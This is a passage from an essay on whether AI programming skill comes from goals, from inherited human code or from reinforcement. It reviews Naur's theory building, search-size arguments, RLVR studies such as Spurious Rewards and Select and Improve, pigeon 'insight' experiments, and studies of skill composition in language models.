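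This counts against strict top-down planning and against simple means-ends analysis, which takes the goal as fixed. It doesn't show that the designers worked without goals. They could recognise a gap in the brief only because they had some idea of what lifts are for, and that idea became more precise as they worked.

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues that the primary aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how running the program solves the problem at hand. A programmer with such a theory can explain what each part of the program does for its users, why it takes the form it does, and how to change it when the users' needs change.

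Naur's best evidence is the story of a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One group wrote it, and a second group set out to extend it for a somewhat larger language. The second group had the compiler's full source code, extensive documentation and advice from the first group. Even so, several of its proposals ignored facilities that the documentation discussed at length, and would have added patches that ruined the design. The first group saw this at once and proposed simple changes that fitted the existing structure.

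If Naur is right, a reward for passing tests may fail to measure much of what makes someone a good programmer, because two programs can pass the same tests while only one is easy to extend. The story is also some evidence against the inheritance view, since the second group had all the code and still lacked the theory. But it is one anecdote about people who had read one program. A learner that has read millions of programs, along with their discussions and later changes, might infer much of the theory behind a new one. Naur's argument also doesn't rule out acquiring a theory through reward, by changing programs and dealing with the consequences.

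### The size of the search

The mathematical argument for goals is that blind search fails even in a very small language. A language with only 50 tokens has 50^20, or about 10^34, strings that are 20 tokens long. Even if a billion of them solved the task, a learner typing at random would succeed about once in 10^25 attempts. At a trillion attempts a second, one success would take roughly 300,000 years. In practice, the learner would never earn a first reward, whereas a programmer who reasons from the goal never considers most of these strings.

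Defenders of reinforcement can reply that rewarding the parts of a program separately shortens the search, as it does when a trainer shapes an animal's behaviour. If a program has four parts and each succeeds once in 100 tries, rewarding them separately cuts the number of attempts from about 10^8 to about 400.

*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) makes the same comparison with a safe. The lock has ten dials, each with 100 settings, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly will need about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the burglar will need about 500. Simon thought that all human problem solving, from the clumsiest to the most insightful, mixes trial and error with this kind of selectivity.

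The dispute is then about who rewards each of the four parts. If a trainer does, the trainer must already know what the parts are, and has therefore done the planning. If the learner judges its own half-written program, it has to compare that program with what the task requires, which comes close to planning in the goal view's sense.

A third possibility is that the learner acquires this judgement from reward. AlphaZero learned to estimate its chance of winning from positions in the middle of a game, and a similar estimate for unfinished programs would show whether the learner was making progress. However, a learner forms such estimates from the outcomes of finished attempts, so if every attempt has failed, it can only learn to expect failure.

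The calculation rules out blind trial for all but the shortest programs, but it doesn't show that the learner must start from a goal. Training on human code could work instead, by making sensible programs probable before the first reward. So could a series of tasks that begins with ones very short programs can solve.

### Tasks with too little data

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related argument in 2020 about how much experience reinforcement needs. He distinguishes agents that do well because their training optimised them for each task from agents that generalise from earlier experience to new tasks, with little or no specific training. He treats the distinction as a spectrum, partly because the boundary between one task and another is somewhat arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero trained against itself and then played against people, who have different styles, which could count as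 the same task or a new one.

Ngo expects training on each task to achieve a lot wherever data is plentiful, but it is scarce for some jobs, such as running a company. A chief executive sets strategy, hires people and writes speeches, and doing each of these well depends on the company's history, culture, competitors and much else. All this would be very hard to simulate, and there are far too few real chief executives to learn from by methods that often need billions of training steps. People manage such jobs by reusing skills they learned elsewhere, and Ngo expects AI systems to do the same. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) similarly suggests that tasks with little training data may be the majority of useful tasks, and that the best way to automate them might be to train agents that can plan, then adapt those agents to particular jobs.

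Programming includes both kinds of task. Writing short functions with tests can supply about as much data as any task could, since a computer can generate and check millions of attempts. Deciding what software a hospital needs, and keeping it useful for ten years, is much more like running a company. Ngo's argument therefore has little force for short, testable functions but considerable force for work like the hospital's software.

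The argument also concerns which tasks an agent trains on. One way to produce general skills, Ngo suggests, is to train a reinforcement learning agent to follow instructions in a simulated world, so that it develops abilities to plan and learn that carry over to real tasks. This is compatible with the view that reinforcement is enough, provided the training is broad.

### Making heuristics on demand

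Thane Ruthenis, who writes on AI alignment, makes the stronger claim that goals are part of general intelligence itself. In *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, he imagines an environment so varied that no set of ready-made rules for handling it would fit in an agent's memory. The agent would keep meeting situations its rules don't cover, so it would need something that generates new rules on the spot. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, he adds that such a generator always needs an objective, because a rule can only be good for some purpose.

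In 2023, Ruthenis doubted that language models have such a generator. In his example, someone sets a variable with a nonsense name to −1 and asks a model for 3 plus that variable. The model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen the name before. Ruthenis thinks it puts the new name and value into slots in a procedure it already has. He suggests that models do everything this way, using more abstract procedures for harder problems, so they can combine and adjust what they learned in training but can't create a new kind of procedure.

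This is hard to test, as Ruthenis admits, because a model that plays a newly invented game well may already have known similar games. He also accepts that a large enough stock of procedures would, in the limit, amount to full general intelligence, though he thinks this is an extremely inefficient way to get there. If recombining known procedures covers nearly every program that anyone wants, the supposed lack of a generator makes little practical difference to programming. Ruthenis also relied partly on the observation that language models had produced no scientific breakthroughs, but AI systems have since proved major open theorems.

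One commenter on the essay pointed out that people had repeatedly been wrong in thinking that some ability, such as playing strategic games or understanding language, needed a core of general intelligence. Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, disagree over a similar question in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Yudkowsky had described GPT-3 as a shallow memoriser of patterns. Ngo replied that memorising and general intelligence lie on a spectrum, because a system that memorises more and more patterns has to start understanding them at a higher level of abstraction. A spectrum seems more plausible to me than a sharp divide, but neither side had looked inside a network to find out.

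Even if programmers need such a generator, reinforcement might build it. A commenter on *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* argued that ordinary prediction and reinforcement could produce one, and that a learned habit could trigger it, such as stopping to think whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (2025) describes an attempt to train something similar. It distinguishes behaviour that is innate, learned by trial and error, taught by others, or planned, and notes that most machine learning concentrates on the first. The researchers gave an agent a model of its environment and let it try out actions in that model before acting. They chose training tasks on which this thinking improved the agent's performance most, and held back one combination of the environment's elements. When the agent met that combination, it solved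 the task on its first real attempt. The environment was far simpler than programming, and the agent's designers had built in the ability to simulate, but training taught the agent to use that ability on something new.

### A forecast about code

*Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*, a collection of comments on Ngo's 2020 work, includes a remark of his that events have since tested. He wrote that he would still be surprised if a language model became smart enough to write good code and do good maths before anyone built agentic AGI, meaning a generally intelligent system that pursues goals. But he would be much less surprised than he once would have been, because AI had already mastered chess, StarCraft and grammatical prose without the well-grounded concepts that people have. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, was sceptical of drawing lessons from such a list, and pointed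 out that writing correct code and proving theorems are hard for both people and computers.

Good code came sooner than Ngo expected. Within a year, Codex was solving more than a quarter of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt, without any reinforcement, and by late 2026 language models were writing and repairing large programs, often with little supervision. Whether they did so before agentic AGI depends on what one counts as AGI. Codex plainly wasn't AGI. Today's best programming systems are harder to classify because they work as agents, running their code, reading the error messages and revising what they wrote until the task is done. But their goal usually comes from the user's request and lasts only as long as the task, so a system can evidently program well without lasting aims of its own.

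## The case that human code supplies the skill and reinforcement selects from it

Proponents of the inheritance view start from results like Codex's, which were achieved without reinforcement. They agree with proponents of the goal view that somebody has to plan a program, but argue that people have already done the planning. By the time a function reaches a public repository, its writer has decided what it is for, divided up the work and discarded the versions that failed. A model that learns to predict such code learns the order in which programmers arranged the steps. Reinforcement then makes the patterns that pass tests more frequent.

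A model may learn more than surface patterns by predicting code. If a function begins by setting a total to zero, the model will predict the last line better if it keeps track of what the total is for. So people who hold this view can accept that language models plan, as long as the models learned to do so from human text.

Pretraining also supplies far more information than reward. An all-or-nothing reward conveys at most one bit per attempt, so ten million attempts yield at most 1.25 megabytes, whereas Codex trained on 159 gigabytes of Python. On a task that the model solves one time in 200, the reward conveys only about 0.05 bits per attempt on average, because failure is usually expected. This comparison overstates pretraining's advantage, since much of that code is repetitive, and AlphaZero learned Go from a single result per game by playing a great many games. Still, it suggests that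 reward can more easily be used to select among programs a model already writes than to specify a new one.

### What a learner never samples

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) also gives a theoretical argument for this view. It starts from the problem of Williams's two-action learner, which never earns a reward for an action it never tries. It then proves that a similar limit applies to language models that learn only from their own attempts. The trained model can produce only those correct answers that the base model could already produce.

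They also derive what happens to the answers that the base model can produce. Suppose training reaches a given average reward while moving the model as little as possible from where it began. The result is

π(y | x) ∝ q(y | x) · exp(β · R(x, y))

where x is the task, y a program, q the base model's probability, R the reward and β the strength of the selection. With an all-or-nothing reward, every correct program gains by the same factor. If exp(β) is 100, the chance of success on Codex's odd-numbers task rises from 17% to about 95%, and on the unscrambling task from 0.5% to about 33%. A chance of one in ten thousand rises to about 1%, and a chance of zero stays at zero. If one correct program was twice as probable as another before training, it is still twice as probable afterwards. This is selection in a very pure form.

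The theorem has little force as stated, because a language model never gives any sequence a probability of exactly zero. The last step of its calculation converts scores into probabilities that are always positive. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and substitute a practical limit, such as one in ten thousand, below which training will rarely sample an answer. Even after 8,192 consecutive failures, the chance of success on each attempt could be as high as 0.037%, at 95% confidence.

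A program's length greatly affects how likely a model is to write it. A model that gives each right token a 90% chance will write one particular 50-token program about once in 200 attempts, but one particular 500-token program only about once in 10^23. Most tasks have many correct programs, but the model may still almost never write a long one in an unfamiliar style.

The practical limit can move during training, though, because rewards on other tasks can raise the chance of a program the model has never sampled. Wu and colleagues prove that, without deliberate exploration, one update can give a rare answer a probability of at most e^β(τ + √(2δ)), where τ is a small threshold and δ measures how far the model has drifted from the base model, summed over all the tokens of an answer. But a drift of only 0.001 per token over 1,000 tokens makes δ equal to 1, and the bound is then greater than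 1, so it rules out nothing. The paper's subtitle was originally "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin", where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It later became "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin", which seems accurate.

### Forward and backward reasoning

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) show selection more directly in an experiment in *Select and Improve*. They wanted to control which methods a model knew before reinforcement began, so they invented a kind of arithmetic that the model was unlikely to have practised. It uses the numbers 0 to 10 and wraps round after 10, as a clock does after 12. Arbitrary symbols stand for the numbers, and their meanings change with every problem.

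Some problems were evaluation problems, which involve applying a list of operations to a starting number to find the result. For example, working modulo 11 and starting from 7, adding 3 gives 10, adding 10 gives 9, and multiplying by 4 gives 3. Others were inversion problems, which involve working back from the result to the starting number, such as finding the number that gives 3 after adding 3 and then 1.

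Evaluation and inversion problems can each be solved by forward or backward reasoning. Forward reasoning applies the operations in order. This is easy for evaluation, but for inversion it means building an equation, here x + 4 = 3, and solving it. Backward reasoning starts from the end and undoes each operation. In the inversion example, 3 minus 1 is 2, and 2 minus 3 wraps round to 10, which is the answer. Backward reasoning also requires building an equation when it is used for evaluation.

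The experimenters trained three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba to imitate 2,048 worked solutions of two to five steps. One version was trained only on forward solutions, one only on backward solutions, and one on an even mixture. All three scored about 80% on new problems of that length. The mixed version had learned both methods but used one or the other at random.

Next came reinforcement on problems of six to nine steps, with a reward only for the right final answer. The forward-only model levelled off near 60% and the backward-only model near 50%, while the mixed model reached at least 95% in all three runs. It had learned to use forward reasoning for evaluation and backward reasoning for inversion. The scores on the longer problems show where each model improved:

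| Solutions imitated | Inversion, before and after reinforcement | Evaluation, before and after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 10.7% → 11.0% | 97.1% → 99.3% |
| Backward only | 38.9% → 96.0% | 11.9% → 11.6% |
| Both | 27.1% → 94.1% | 64.3% → 97.1% |

No new strategy appeared. The forward-only model never learned to undo the operations, although doing so would have earned it many more rewards.

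But reinforcement also made models better at using a method they already had. The backward-only model had no other method to switch to, yet its score on long inversion problems rose from 39% to 96%. Krishnamurthy and colleagues call this strategy improvement and distinguish it from strategy selection. The improvement depended on hard problems. When they used problems of two to five steps for reinforcement instead, the score fell to about 26%. In the mixed model, the choice of method settled within about 40 updates, but accuracy kept rising long afterwards.

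The failure to discover a second method is weaker evidence than it looks. Guessing among 11 possible answers succeeds 9% of the time, so a model scoring 11% was getting most of its rewards by luck, and those rewards reinforced whatever reasoning preceded the lucky guesses. A program rarely passes a good set of tests by luck. The models had also been trained on the worked solutions 20 times, which may have made them much less likely to try any other method than they were after pretraining. A base model that has read about many methods, and has not been trained so narrowly on any of them, might do better.

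### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

If reinforcement mostly brings out what a model already has, even a poor reward might do the job. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a larger model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Before reinforcement it solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. They trained it with several rewards and kept everything else the same:

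| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing: a random half of attempts | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so whatever produced the 21.4-point gain must have been in the model already. Shao and colleagues identified one candidate, the model's habit of writing Python. It did so in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its answers were right 61% of the time with Python and 28% without. After training with random rewards, it wrote Python in about 95% of its answers. Forcing it to begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening cut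 the score of one of Meta's Llama models from 36.8% to 15.2%. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards favour whatever the model already tends to do because of clipping, the limit that group relative policy optimisation puts on each update. Random rewards push a token's probability up and down equally on average, but the limit is proportional to that probability. With a 20% limit, a token at 60% can rise to 72%, whereas a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. When the researchers removed clipping, random rewards no longer gave a consistent gain.

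*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) disputes this and attributes the gains to test problems that the model had memorised. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for a Llama model. On a benchmark whose problems had not leaked into the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) locates a switch from reasoning to memorised answers in particular layers of the network. However, in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that clipping is too weak to act as a learning signal, and report similar gains on Llama models, which memorisation by Qwen can't explain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on only two tasks, where it hardly ever wrote code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, treats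 the question as open.

If memorisation explains the results, these experiments support the inheritance view less than they seem to, because a memorised answer is inherited but isn't a skill. They also don't show that correct rewards only select from skills the model already has. On the 2025 AIME problems, written after the models' training data ended, correct rewards clearly did better, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With correct rewards, the model's use of Python first rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in words. Shao and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was learning something real.

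### Backtracking, checking and a few decisions

DeepSeek-R1 attracted attention partly because it backtracked more often as training went on, stopping to reconsider and try another approach. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues that found these "aha moments" already present in base models. Gandhi and colleagues also found backtracking and checking in base models that year. Venhoff and colleagues concluded that models trained to reason at length mainly learn *when* to use such behaviours.

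Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how much the timing matters by comparing, on 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement. The base model wrote "Wait" about 0.3 times per answer and the trained model about 5.7 times. Reinforcement raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

They then used the two models together to generate each answer. Wherever the models' choices of next token differed, they used the trained model's choice. The base model supplied the rest. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but accuracy rose to 18.4%, which captured about 90% of the full gain. Two other pairs of models gave similar results on MATH-500.

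The trained model usually began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its accuracy to 13.2%, which accounted for about 35% of the gain. The later choices contributed more, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't reproduce them with simple rules. A rule that inserted "Wait" at plausible points lowered accuracy to 4.5%. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the borrowed tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

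This supports the inheritance view because the base model could do nearly all the work once something steered it. But 4% of an answer averaging about 6,200 tokens is roughly 250 tokens, and choosing 250 words in someone else's essay could completely change its argument. Knowing when a line of reasoning has gone wrong is also a large part of skill, in programming as much as in mathematics.

The experiment counts against one simple version of the view, in which reinforcement only makes the base model's most likely answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues did this directly with a sampling method that favours answers to which the base model already gives high probability. It recovered about 18% of the gain on MATH-500 and brought no consistent gain on AIME. But the method had no information about which answers were correct, so selection by reward could still account for the rest.

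Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. Programming may well be similar, since it also requires long, exact sequences, but the proportions may differ.

### Where the first programmers got the skill

The inheritance view explains how a language model could learn to program, but not how the first programmers learned. The people who programmed the earliest electronic computers had no existing code to learn from. They inherited mathematics, logic and the practice of writing out procedures for human clerks, but they still had to turn these into a new kind of work. If they did this by planning, the goal view is right about the origin of the skill, whereas the reinforcement view is right if they did it by trying things and keeping what worked. A defender can reasonably reply that the claim was only ever about language models, but then the view answers a narrower question.

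It's also unclear whether "selection" rules out invention. Natural selection acts only on variants that already exist, yet it produced the eye, because each round of selection changed which variants could arise next. Reinforcement could work the same way. Krishnamurthy and colleagues' mixed model had imitated solutions of at most five steps, and after further reinforcement it solved problems of up to 15 steps almost perfectly. But it still used the two methods it had started with, and the same team found that reinforcement taught a model to chain problems together only if the worked solutions already included short chains.

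Repeated selection also needs a continuing supply of variants, which reinforcement tends to reduce. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 answers from the base model had an average of 15.6 different openings, compared with 3.2 for the trained model. The number of different final answers fell much less, from 9.4 to 8.0, so the trained model was still trying a range of solutions. A trainer can also reward variety or keep supplying harder problems. Krishnamurthy and colleagues consider perhaps the most important question left open by their work to be how reinforcement gets beyond selecting and refining existing strategies.

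## Do separately rewarded skills combine into new ones?

The reinforcement view of long programs assumes that reinforcement can get beyond the strategies it starts with by combining them. A group at Harvard tested this assumption on pigeons in the early 1980s, and several groups have since tested it on language models.

### The pigeon, the box and the banana

In 1917 the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described hanging a banana out of reach of six chimpanzees in a room with a wooden crate. They jumped for it and failed. Then one of them paced for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate closer, and jumped from it to pull the banana down. Köhler argued that solving a problem does not always require trial and error, and credited the animal with insight. But he knew little about what his chimpanzees had learned earlier in life.

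Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues gave pigeons the same problem in *'Insight' in the pigeon* (1984). Pigeons don't normally push objects towards targets or climb on them to reach other things, so the researchers could control how each bird acquired these skills. They rewarded a bird with grain for pushing a small cardboard box towards a green spot, which they moved around the edge of the cage, but not for pushing when the spot was absent. Separately, they fixed the box to the floor under a toy banana and rewarded the bird for climbing up and pecking the banana. They also left the bird alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at the banana.

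In the test, the banana hung 41 centimetres above the floor, the box stood some way off and the spot was gone. No bird had earned food for pushing the box while the banana was there. The first three birds each stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, each began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course on the way. When the box was underneath the banana, the bird stopped pushing, climbed up and pecked the banana.

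Epstein and colleagues varied the training of other birds to find out which parts mattered:

| What the bird had learned | Birds | What happened in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing towards a target; climbing and pecking | 4 | All solved it, one only after the researchers dimmed the bright filming lights |
| The same, but without learning to give up jumping and flying | 1 | Jumped and flew at the banana for several minutes, then solved it after about 7 |
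| Aimless pushing; climbing and pecking | 2 | Pushed the box all over the cage; one happened to stop in the right place after more than 14 minutes |
| Climbing and pecking, but no pushing | 2 | Never pushed the box |
| Pecking, but no climbing, with the box already under the banana | 2 | Stretched towards the banana, then gave up |

The groups are tiny, but the pattern is clear. Birds that had both skills put them together without any reward for doing so, and birds that lacked one didn't invent it.

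Epstein and colleagues explain the performance moment by moment. At first the banana and the box prompt competing behaviours, so the bird looks confused. It soon stops reaching for the banana because reaching is no longer rewarded. It then turns to the box and pushes it. Once the box is under the banana, the bird faces the scene in which it learned to climb. They call this last step automatic chaining, because the bird's own action produces the cue for the next one.

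The researchers were less sure why the birds pushed the box *towards the banana*. Birds that had learned to push it towards the spot but had never pecked the banana did not push it towards the banana. After learning to peck the banana, they did. So past rewards for pecking the banana had led the birds to push the box towards it, although the researchers had rewarded pushing only towards the spot.

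### Did the pigeons understand what the box was for?

Critics disputed the word "insight". Epstein (1984) replied in *Pigeons Canaries and Problem Solving* that the birds met all the traditional criteria for it, since a period of apparent confusion gave way to a sudden and entirely appropriate performance. Epstein also argued that established principles of learning explained this performance. If so, "insight" describes how the behaviour looks rather than how the bird produced it.

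Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, tested whether the birds understood what the box was for. They first repeated the original experiment. One of their two pigeons pushed the box around for 20 minutes, often close to the banana, but never climbed on it. In training, food had arrived as soon as the box reached the target, so the bird may have learned to keep pushing until it was fed. The researchers then delayed the food by two seconds and stopped rewarding anything the bird did with the box when the target was absent. In the next test, the bird solved the problem in 128 seconds, and every push brought the box nearer the banana. The way it first learned to push had earned food in training, but it couldn't lead on to climbing because the bird hadn't learned when to stop.

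In the second experiment, the birds learned to push two boxes of the same size and colour. One had a flat top, and the other had a funnel and blunt metal spikes that made it almost impossible to stand on. A bird that understood why it was moving a box should have ignored the spiked one. But one pigeon pushed both boxes about and never reached the banana. Another reached it in all three tests, but spent most of its effort in the second test on the spiked box. When only the flat box was present, this bird reached the banana in 24 seconds. It could tell the boxes apart, because it quickly learned to push only one of them when only that one earned food.

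Cook and Fowler conclude that the pigeons were chaining rewarded behaviours without understanding how the box helped. That seems right to me, though the evidence comes from two birds, and neither had practised standing on the flat-topped box used in the test. The pigeons combined skills successfully when almost everything they had learned to do with the objects was useful, but their behaviour became disorganised when two equally rewarded options competed. In *The Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires of Behavior in a Pigeon* (Epstein, 1987), one pigeon combined four skills, including opening a door, but the task required all four. These results are a problem for the reinforcement view of programming, because a programmer usually has hundreds of familiar functions available and needs to ignore nearly all of them.

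### Nested functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran a comparable experiment on a language model. They wrote 25 functions that alter a string of characters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One removes adjacent repeats and another reverses the string. A problem that applies these two in turn to "tiheass" produces "tiheas" and then "saehit". The model had to predict the final string by reasoning in words, without running code.

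The model, an eight-billion-parameter Llama, first learned the functions one at a time. The researchers showed it a function's definition and an input, collected ten answers and kept the correct ones. They then trained it to reproduce about 116,000 of these answers without the definitions, so it had to remember what each function name meant. This method, called rejection fine-tuning, isn't reinforcement in the strict sense, but the model learns only from its own answers that passed a correctness check.

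Next came reinforcement with an all-or-nothing reward. The researchers divided the functions into two sets, used one for this stage and built the test problems from the other. They compared reinforcement on single functions, reinforcement on nested pairs, and further rejection fine-tuning on the same kind of pairs:

| Second stage of training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on single functions | below 25% | near zero |
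| Reinforcement on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Rejection fine-tuning on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Reinforcement on pairs also raised accuracy on four-function problems from about 1% to 15%, although the model had practised nothing longer than a pair.

A rough calculation helps to explain the first row. The chance of solving a pair is about

c × p₁ × p₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the chances of getting each function right and c is the chance that the model combines them properly. After reinforcement on single functions, the model got about 90% of single-function problems right, so p₁ × p₂ was about 0.81. Its accuracy on pairs was below 25%, which puts c below about 0.31. The true figure may be somewhat higher, since the first function can produce a longer string than the model is used to handling. Still, more practice at single functions could hardly have helped, because p₁ and p₂ were already high.

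The model's errors support this reading. Yuan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the model's answers to three-function problems. Without reinforcement on pairs, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its failures and misread it in more than a third. After reinforcement on pairs, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common failure was a mistake within a single function.

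If c measures a general skill, that skill should carry over to other tasks. Yuan and colleagues tested this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved 17% of three-number puzzles. Without any reinforcement on Countdown, training the model by reinforcement on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and training it on a mixture that included nested pairs raised it to 35%. A model that had the same string training but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely. Skill at combining seems to be partly general, but it only helps on a new task if the model already knows that task's basics.

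This skill may not have been new. Llama had been pretrained on a great deal of code, which is full of nested functions. Training on 116,000 single-function answers may have taught it to stop after one function, in which case reinforcement on pairs partly restored an earlier behavior. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by pretraining a model only on chains of symbol-rewriting steps, so they knew everything in its training data. They then rewarded only correct final answers. The model learned to solve held-out problems that the pretrained version rarely solved even with many more attempts. As in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, rejection fine-tuning did worse, improving at first and then levelling off.

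It isn't clear why reinforcement did better than imitation in both experiments. It may be because rejection fine-tuning discards failed attempts, while reinforcement also trains the model on them. For example, when a model answers after applying only one of two functions, the policy-gradient rule makes that mistake less likely.

### When reinforcement found no combinations

Krishnamurthy and colleagues got a different result with chained problems in their clock-like arithmetic. In a chain, the answer to one part becomes a number in the next. For example, the first part might be to find the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 5, which is 1. The second might then be to find the number that gives 1 when added to that answer, which is 0.

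Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained two versions of a model on worked solutions to ordinary problems, and included two-part chains for only one of them. They then trained both versions with reinforcement on chains of three to five parts. The version that had seen two-part chains improved substantially, while the other did not improve at all, although it had learned to solve each kind of part separately. They say this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

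The two results may differ because Yuan and colleagues began reinforcement with pairs, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with three parts. If a model passes each answer on correctly one time in ten, it will join a pair in 10% of attempts but make all four joins of a five-part chain in only one attempt in 10,000. Lucky guesses would also far outnumber those rare successes, because there are only 11 possible answers. Using reinforcement to train a model on two-part chains, when it had never seen one before, would test this explanation.

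*Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (Ma and Anand, 2026) did include pairs, and the task was to write programs. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model saw three examples of a grid of coloured cells before and after a change, and had to write a program that made the change. It could use 119 functions, such as ones that rotate, mirror or recolour a grid. The model first learned to imitate 450 single-function programs. Reinforcement on tasks needing up to five functions then produced almost no success on pairs.

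Before reinforcement, the model had failed all 500 two-function tasks, with 512 attempts at each. No success in 256,000 attempts implies an average success rate below about one in 85,000, at 95% confidence, so reinforcement had practically no successes to reward. Yuan and colleagues' model, by contrast, could already solve about 5% of three-function problems when reinforcement began. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts would contain a success more than half the time, and two-function problems were easier still.

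The results probably differ because the string problems state which functions to apply and in what order, whereas Ma and Anand's model had to work that out from the grids. The 119 functions form about 14,000 ordered pairs, even before the model chooses a colour or a size for any of them. Most programming is closer to the grid task. However, the model wrote its programs without reasoning first. Artificially generated reasoning in the worked examples made no difference, but Ma and Anand did not test free exploration and backtracking in ordinary language.

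Imitation taught the model to combine functions, but only when the examples required more than one. Mirroring a grid top to bottom and then left to right is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees, so one function can solve an example that uses both mirrors. After training on 100 examples that needed two functions, the model solved 18.3% of new pairs of functions within 64 attempts, compared with at most about 1% after training on examples that one function could solve.

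Success also depended on the choice of grids. If every example grid is symmetrical, mirroring it and then changing a colour gives the same result as changing the colour alone, so the examples don't show that the mirror is needed. Without grids chosen to rule out such shortcuts, success fell from 18.3% to 6.9%.

Reinforcement added little after that, so the model learned nearly everything in this experiment from the worked examples. Reinforcement raised the success rate within 64 attempts by about two percentage points, but the advantage disappeared at 512 attempts. Partial credit for correct pieces of a program or for correct output grids didn't help. With 250 two-function examples instead of 100, the model solved 33.6% of the tasks without any reinforcement.

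### Bouncing balls

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) obtained a much better result with programs in an ordinary style. Their model had to write a program that calculates where an object bouncing inside a polygon will be at a given moment, and they checked its answers against a physics simulator. The six kinds of task involved a rotating object, a rotating container, a moving container, gravity, several containers, or several objects.

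They trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen model for 300 steps on a mixture of 1,000 tasks of each kind, with an all-or-nothing reward. For a long time almost nothing succeeded. Around step 200, success on the training tasks jumped to about 70%. They then tried the model on other tasks:

| Test | Success after reinforcement |
|---|---|
| New tasks as easy as those in training | 70–85% |
| Somewhat harder tasks | 50–75% |
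| Medium difficulty | 15–50% |
| Hard | below 10% |
| Unseen combinations, such as a moving container with gravity | 60–70% |
| Qualitatively new motion | near zero |

Before reinforcement, the model solved almost none of the combinations. If it solved 70–85% of the tasks for each skill afterward, and failures on the two skills were independent, it would solve about 49–72% of pairs. It actually solved 60–70%, which is within that range, so combining the skills seems to have added almost no difficulty. In the formula above, c was close to 1.

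This may be partly because the skills had a lot in common. All six kinds of task require code that detects a collision and works out the rebound, and Sun and colleagues interpret the jump at step 200 as the point when the model began to write this code reliably. Before training, the model may have failed the combined tasks because it got this shared code wrong, rather than because it couldn't combine gravity with a moving wall. Training a model that could already simulate a simple bounce would show how much it had to learn about combining skills.

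The failure on new kinds of motion is surprising, because a fully correct simulator ought to handle cases such as an object that bounces straight up and down forever with no sideways drift. Sun and colleagues think such cases require the model to discover new regularities, but it's also possible that the programs were less general than their success on ordinary tests implied.

Several of the same researchers had found that skills combined much less well in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement on separate skills often raised accuracy on each above 69%. If combining the skills added no difficulty, the models should have solved nearly half the problems that needed both, but they failed in almost every case. The exceptions involved conceptually close skills that training had reinforced well.

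Sun and colleagues explain the contrast by saying that the programs combine *structurally*, while the mathematical ideas had to be combined *strategically*. Gravity changes the object's speed at each step, and a moving container changes the position of the walls. A programmer can write each change in its own part of the program, and the two will usually work together. In mathematics, the hard part is often seeing that two ideas are connected at all. Someone may know how to count the ways of making change for a pound and how to multiply polynomials, without realising that multiplying the right polynomials gives the count.

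This explanation is plausible, but the two studies differ in more than their subject, so comparing them doesn't test it directly. It also wouldn't apply to all programming. Adding a spelling checker to a text editor is mostly structural, but inventing a faster way to compare two documents is strategic in the same sense as the mathematics.

### Which combinations come first

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) argue in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that many tests of composition confuse two abilities. The first is handling longer compositions, such as four nested functions instead of two, which may only require a model to repeat a procedure. The second is putting familiar operations into a new arrangement of the same length. They separated the two with Countdown, where every solution has an explicit structure.

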